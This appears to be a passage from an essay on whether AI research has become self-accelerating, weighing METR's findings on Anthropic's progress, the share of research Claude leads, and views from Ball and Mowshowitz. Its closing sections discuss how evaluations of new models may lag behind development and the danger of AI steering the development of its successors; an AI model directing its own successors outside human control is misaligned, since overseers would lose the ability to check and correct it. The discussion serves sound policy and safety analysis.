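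This objection is strong against the idea that Anthropic's progress has begun to sustain itself, but weaker against METR's attribution. Running a million AI agents costs money, yet the agents still do the research, just as human researchers do when a company pays their salaries. But the money comes from outside the loop, so if investors stopped increasing it each year, the acceleration might stop too.

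In the feedback model of Cunningham and colleagues, feedback at half the threshold for sustaining an acceleration eventually makes progress $1/(1 - 0.5) = 2$ times as fast. If everything except training computation has sped up threefold, as in the earlier example, the feedback would need to be at two-thirds of the threshold. METR's result therefore doesn't require self-sustaining feedback. It doesn't rule it out either, because feedback above the threshold can look much the same at first, and an increase from one rate to another, measured over a year, can't show whether the rate will keep rising.

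METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, so it isn't confident about this. Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That estimate seems much too precise, because the trend's recent slope could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one.

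Others think Ball's distinction is correct today but that the situation it describes is changing quickly. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says people still supply the goal of an engineering project but no longer need to supply the method. It also says Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but is much weaker at choosing which goals to pursue. So specifying a task takes less human work than it used to. A researcher who once had to write out each step of an experiment may now only need to say what she wants to find out.

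Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. It reported in September that the share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, who extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly carry out nearly all of it by the end of that year.

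The rise is large, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the share of tasks that AI leads doesn't measure its influence over a project. Suppose one of a project's 100 tasks is deciding what the project is for. An AI that led the other 99 would have a 99% share, but a person would still have made the choice on which everything else depended. Todd's extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to hand over than the earlier ones, but METR's finding about the most important parts of training suggests that they are harder.

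OpenAI describes a similar division of labour. In September it said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days, while people still set its research priorities. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance the field by March 2028. That would be much closer to strong recursion, but the target is not evidence that OpenAI will reach it.

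By the self-application test, Anthropic's AI systems already help to change the core of their successors by working on the code and data that produce new weights. People cannot change their own brains in any comparable way. But people at Anthropic still direct the process, and so far the self-improving system has been the company, including both its people and its AI.

### What follows for catastrophic risk

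Ball thinks that letting AI control the development of its successors would be a bad idea, and supports laws to keep people in control in practice as well as in name. He doesn't think this justifies banning AI as a tool in AI research. He accepts that weak recursion could make the best systems much more dangerous within a year or so, including in biology, chemistry and codebreaking. But the same abilities could bring new medicines and materials, and help people find and fix flaws in software. AI companies also rely on AI to monitor their agents and study how models work, so a ban could make AI less safe. He would instead require the largest companies to accept outside evaluators, report serious incidents and submit to audits.

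Mowshowitz concludes that "we are running out of time" and that continuing at this speed would probably kill everyone, though he also says that governments could stop the companies or that the estimates could be wrong. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. If METR is right, Anthropic has meanwhile continued to speed up.

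The danger could arise before strong recursion does. In its May review, METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely. People might still set every goal and be able to understand each new model given enough time, but the next model might arrive before they had finished studying it.

METR's own work shows how this could happen. It published its review of the models of 15 July sixteen weeks later, on 5 November. By then, Anthropic had finished training at least one newer model. If development is twice as fast as before, a review that takes the same time leaves twice as large a gap between the models people have checked and the models that exist.

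Earlier access would help to close that gap. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team access like that of its employees for future risk assessments. Ball's argument is also a partial answer, because AI could speed up the checking as well as the research. If it sped up both equally, reviewers would not fall behind.

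That seems unlikely at present. METR measured progress on tasks whose answers a program or another model can grade, and neither can grade whether a new model will behave safely in situations nobody has tested. A ban on using AI in AI research would slow development but also take away the tools that help reviewers keep up. Delaying the release and internal use of new models until reviewers have finished would give them more time and let them keep those tools, provided that companies waited for the results.
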